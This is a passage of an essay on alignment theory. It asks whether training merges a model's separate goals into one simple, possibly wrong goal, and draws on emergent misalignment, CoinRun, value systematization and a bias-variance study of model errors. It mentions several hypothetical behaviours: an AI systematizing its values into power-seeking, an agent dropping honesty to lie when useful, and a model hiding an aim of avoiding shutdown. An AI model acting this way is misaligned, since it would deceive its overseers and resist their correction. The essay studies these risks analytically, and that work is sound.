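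How broad the misbehavior is also depends on how one divides up the subject matter. Soligo explains in a comment that the group uses "domain" to mean a category of meaning, so going from a wrong vitamin recommendation to bad answers on non-medical questions counts as crossing domains. She adds that the concept of misalignment in these models generalizes at a higher level than people would expect. If the concept was already there after pretraining, fine-tuning strengthened one tendency that already covered many contexts, rather than merging several goals that the model had learned separately.

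The findings of Zhang and colleagues support the same conclusion. They describe the misalignment as broad but uneven, and they could predict how badly a model would answer particular questions after narrow fine-tuning from its internal activity on those questions beforehand. A tendency that was already stronger in some contexts than in others would produce this pattern, but a single objective that the model serves everywhere would not obviously do so.

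The steering vector is also a poor test of whether goals stay separate, because the model adds the same vector on every input. The adapters provide better evidence because their effect can vary with the input, and training still favored the general solution.

### CoinRun and the wrong simple goal

Even if training favors one simple aim, that aim may not be the intended one. In the standard example, the CoinRun agent ran past the coin to the end of the level.

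People on both sides of the dispute about counting arguments have cited this experiment. One defender of Belrose and Pope's position emphasized that training on only a few levels with a randomly placed coin repaired the agent, although an astronomical number of strange policies also fit those levels. Nearly all of those policies are more complicated than collecting the coin, so on this reading simplicity selected the right goal as soon as the data ruled out the wrong one. A critic replied that even after weighting goals by what training prefers, those that generalize badly still vastly outnumber those that generalize as intended. The defender answered that the same argument would predict that image classifiers and language assistants generalize badly too, yet assistants trained to follow instructions in English can follow them in other languages.

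In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope question whether there is a precise inner goal to get right. They use an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black dots catch the same flies, so evolution cannot select one over the other. Fodor saw this as a problem for the theory of natural selection, but Belrose and Pope see it as a reason to give up the idea of precise inner goals. They argue that selection only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

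Much therefore depends on which situations are likely. In CoinRun, two aims that had looked identical led to different behavior once the coin was moved. Merging goals increases this risk. Ten rules that each work in their own context may fail one at a time, but a single goal that replaces them can produce the same behavior as all ten in training and fail everywhere else.

### Value systematization

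*Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes how such a replacement could happen. Ngo uses the term for an agent coming to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. He compares this to physicists coming to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and suggests "grokking values" as a summary.

Just as a simpler scientific theory has to fit the data, simpler values have to fit the agent's existing values and goals, a requirement that Ngo calls conservatism. His clearest human example of simplifying values is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximizing welfare, even when this leads to conclusions that most people find hard to accept. They put far more weight on simplicity than on conservatism. Someone who extends concern for friends and family to a much wider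 circle has made a more conservative change.

An AI system might start with several values that its training rewarded, such as curiosity, gaining access to tools and stockpiling resources, and systematize them into the goal of gaining power over the world. Another might start with human morality and cooperation with other AI systems, and end with benevolence toward all agents. Ngo is concerned that systematizing could undermine good values the agent already has. For example, a person who values honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty is only a means to an end, and start lying whenever it is useful. He criticizes shard theory on the same grounds, because negotiation among many values may leave some of them with almost no influence.

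Gradient descent could merge a model's separate goals because it is biased toward simplicity, but it also changes the network slowly, which tends to preserve existing goals. The model could also contribute by reasoning about how to trade off its goals in a new situation. Further training could then build its conclusions into its parameters.

Ngo expects AI systems to systematize less than people do, because brains are under tighter limits on size and data. This fits the delivery robot calculation, in which ten rules took up about 2% of total storage. He also questions how much simpler systematizing makes a model overall, since pursuing a simple value such as total welfare may require more complex strategies. The robot's objective of waiting where the next parcel will appear similarly required a forecast of demand.

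Ngo also describes an opposite process, value concretization. Suppose a model values acquiring resources, and further training takes place only in environments where money is the only resource. Valuing money then earns just as much reward, and if that is simpler to represent, the broader value may disappear. The two processes can also combine. If all but one of a model's values merge, the remaining one becomes disproportionately complex, and the easiest simplification may be to drop it. He accepts that the whole theory is very speculative.

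### Conflicts between values

His main reason to expect a mind to systematize its values is that separate values leave some questions without a clear answer. Many people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley onto one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone onto the tracks to stop it. They may also think that using a lever rather than one's hands makes no moral difference. Their rules support different answers and lack the procedure for choosing among them that a systematized value provides.

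A commenter asked why conflicting values are a problem, since people constantly go with whichever value feels stronger at the moment. On this view, an agent with conflicting values doesn't have to fix anything. In the same discussion, Thane Ruthenis made the related objection that someone torn between two moral rules may hesitate but eventually acts, and that one can model this as maximizing $u_1 + u_2$, where each term scores an action by one of the rules.

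Suppose the delivery robot's rule for charging has a strength of 100 minus its battery percentage, and its rule for going to the bakery at eight has a strength of 60. When both apply, the robot charges if its battery is below 40% and otherwise goes to the bakery. It can always choose between the two rules without a broader goal.

Ngo replied that this only moves the problem, because the answer is very sensitive to the strengths. If the battery was always more than half full at eight in the morning during training, a strength of 90 for the bakery rule would have earned the same reward as 60. But at 90 the robot would go to the bakery even with 11% charge left, so its choice in a real conflict would depend on which strength training happened to produce.

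The objection seems right that an agent with separate values can still act, and Ngo seems right that its choices can be arbitrary. But this arbitrariness may not lead the values to merge. Gradient descent cannot respond to conflicts that never occur in training, and when conflicts do occur, the reward can adjust the strengths of the rules without merging them. The pressure to merge them has to come from an agent that notices the arbitrariness and wants to remove it. Ngo expects highly capable minds to find and correct parts of their thinking that don't make sense.

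Even that agent could settle its conflicts without simplifying its values. Another commenter suggested adding exceptions, such as "in this situation, rule X wins over rule Y". Chess experts seem to learn this way, as their rules become finer and full of exceptions. An agent that did this would end up with more complicated values than it started with.

The sum $u_1 + u_2$ also shows that a consistent objective need not be compact. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of 10,000 scores, one for each rule, has a single objective in the mathematical sense and never works against itself. But writing down the sum takes at least as many bits as writing down the rules. So even if rational agents must behave as if they maximized one function, that function need not be short.

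People may also be a poor guide to whether an AI system's goals would merge. One commenter proposed that people simplify their morality partly for social reasons, because moral philosophers win status with simple theories and because simple values are easier to display to others. Another cited Jonathan Haidt's finding that grounding all of morality in harm is most common among educated Westerners. If culture explains much of this tendency, there is less reason to expect it in an AI system that has not absorbed the same habits.

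### Ruthenis's compiled goal

A year before that discussion, *Value Formation* (Ruthenis, 2022) had described in more detail how reasoning could turn heuristics into a goal. A simplified version follows.

1. Training first produces heuristics, each of which responds to some part of the agent's model of the world.
2. In a complex environment, training then produces general-purpose search. It cannot simply aim the search at the reward, because the agent may have no concept of the reward yet. Bypassing the heuristics would also lose the skills they contain.
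3. At first, therefore, the heuristics supply the search with its goals.
4. The search procedure begins to work out what each heuristic tends to achieve, and treats the answer as a clue to what the whole agent is for.
5. It looks for a broader goal that would explain several of these narrower ones, and pursues that goal directly.

Suppose the delivery robot notices that going to the bakery at eight and going to the depot when it snows both keep customers' waiting times short. It may adopt short waiting times as its goal and stop caring about the bakery and the depot. If the bakery then loses its customers, the robot stops going there, while a robot with the separate rule would keep going every morning. Ruthenis gives the human example of a man who grew up with expensive cars and silk pillows, decides that he really values status, and is then happy to exchange the cars and pillows for yachts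 and champagne.

The account gives several reasons why separate goals would merge. An agent whose goals change from moment to moment can work against itself, like a robot that moves crates to the north depot every morning and back to the south depot every evening. Going through a long list of goals before each decision is slow. A broad goal also guides the agent in unfamiliar surroundings, where the triggers of its old rules may never appear. However, an agent works against itself only if its goals interact, and the robot's trips to the bakery and the charging station mostly do not.

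Some goals have nothing to unite them, such as Ruthenis's example of a person's taste in fruit and their opinion of the Oxford comma. The agent keeps such goals separate and weighs them against each other according to their strength. The process may therefore end with one goal or several, though Ruthenis expects far fewer goals than there were heuristics.

Two agents with the same heuristics could compile them into different goals if the heuristics become active in a different order. For example, a person who likes pictures of spiders and facts about them, and who lives where there are few spiders, may conclude "I like spiders". After moving somewhere with many spiders, they discover that they fear having them nearby, and either suppress the fear or decide that they like spiders from a distance. If all three reactions had been equally active from the start, the person might instead have developed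 a mild interest mixed with dislike.

A reader who thinks in terms of shards objected in a comment that coherence does not imply a single target. On this view, utility is "more like a contextual yardstick governing tradeoffs", for example between chances to eat ice cream and chances to make diamonds. The commenter also saw no reason for the heuristics to lose control to the search procedure, which could remain a tool for them. Ruthenis answered that goals such as diamonds and ice cream cannot merge, and that the agent would pursue a weighted combination of them. This is a substantial concession, because the account then predicts fewer goals, and a single one only if they happen to share a purpose.

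### Broader goals as means

By the time of the exchange with Ngo, Ruthenis had moved away from this model. If an agent values X, Y and Z, then discovering a simple W that accounts for all three gives it no reason to care about W instead. It may use W as a shortcut in planning, but it should keep checking that W still serves X, Y and Z.

Ruthenis now attributes apparent systematization to people modeling the world at different levels of detail. Someone who loves Alice and Bob and works on national policy will try to improve the economy as a means of helping them, because the economy affects them. If people gradually come to care about the economy for its own sake, they do so because they lose track of why they started. An ideal agent would not lose track.

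Ngo agreed that an agent with a perfect model of the world might keep its original values in this way. But real agents have incomplete models, and their values are often too vague to survive a better understanding. For example, before Darwin, people had a loose notion that organisms suit their environments, and the theory of evolution changed that notion because it had never been well defined. An agent that understands its values better could find that some of them need replacing too. Ruthenis replied that the agent would have to care more about simplicity than about the values it was giving up, because a preference for simplicity alone would favor having no values.

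The two positions predict different behavior only when the broad goal conflicts with the original values, as when improving the economy would hurt Alice and Bob. Researchers could set up a similar conflict for a trained model, but they would need to know which values the model had before it began to reason about them.

### Whether errors become more systematic

If capable models do tend toward one goal, and it is the wrong one, their mistakes should have a common direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether mistakes become more systematic as models grow and tasks get harder. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

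$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the group's term for the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose a delivery robot stops on average three blocks too far east, with a standard deviation of four blocks. Its error is $9 + 16 = 25$, and its error-incoherence is $16/25 = 0.64$. A better robot stops on average one block too far east, with a standard deviation of two. Its error is $1 + 4 = 5$, but its error-incoherence is $4/5 = 0.8$. Error-incoherence can therefore rise even when behavior becomes less erratic, because variance can fall proportionally less than squared bias, as it did here.

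The group tested models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family) on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, but difficulty did not fully explain the pattern. Among answers to the same question, those with longer than usual reasoning were more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

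The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though that second trend was noisy. Allowing more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in most models. Averaging several answers reduced it much more, because averaging reduces variance without changing bias. A robot acting in a real town usually gets only one attempt, but if the first robot could average four, its variance would fall from 16 to 4 and its error-incoherence from 0.64 to about 0.31.

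The group also trained transformers of different sizes to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function. They compare this to training a mesa-optimizer. Larger transformers reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests they learned the target sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to fail in inconsistent ways than by pursuing a stable wrong goal. Their measurements support the claim about inconsistency better than the claim about goals. The transformers became more incoherent with size even though the optimizer they imitated had only one objective, so high error-incoherence is compatible with a single goal pursued unreliably. A robot with ten unrelated goals could also show no variance, if it always did the same thing in the same context. Repeating one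 task many times therefore measures how reliable a model is, not how many goals it has. To learn about goals, researchers would have to vary the context and check whether the errors in different contexts serve a common end.

The open-ended safety questions come closer to this. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked a question about being disconnected, and across such questions its answers varied more when its reasoning was longer. A model with a settled aim of avoiding shutdown would probably answer more consistently, unless it was hiding that aim. But the researchers measured variety by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and answers can differ in meaning without expressing different goals.

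Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Systems that optimize a fixed objective make up zero percent of all the ways a system could change over time. That is true, but straight lines also make up zero percent of polynomials with many terms, and a mild penalty on the higher terms is enough for training to find a straight line.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a further limit: their tasks had clear right answers, which the models' training presumably aimed at. When the training objective differs from what the developers intended, the difference adds a bias that greater capability does not remove. They worry that this bias would come to dominate the error as the other parts shrink. A robot whose employer rewards the wrong thing would then make the same kind of mistake every day, whether it has one goal or several.
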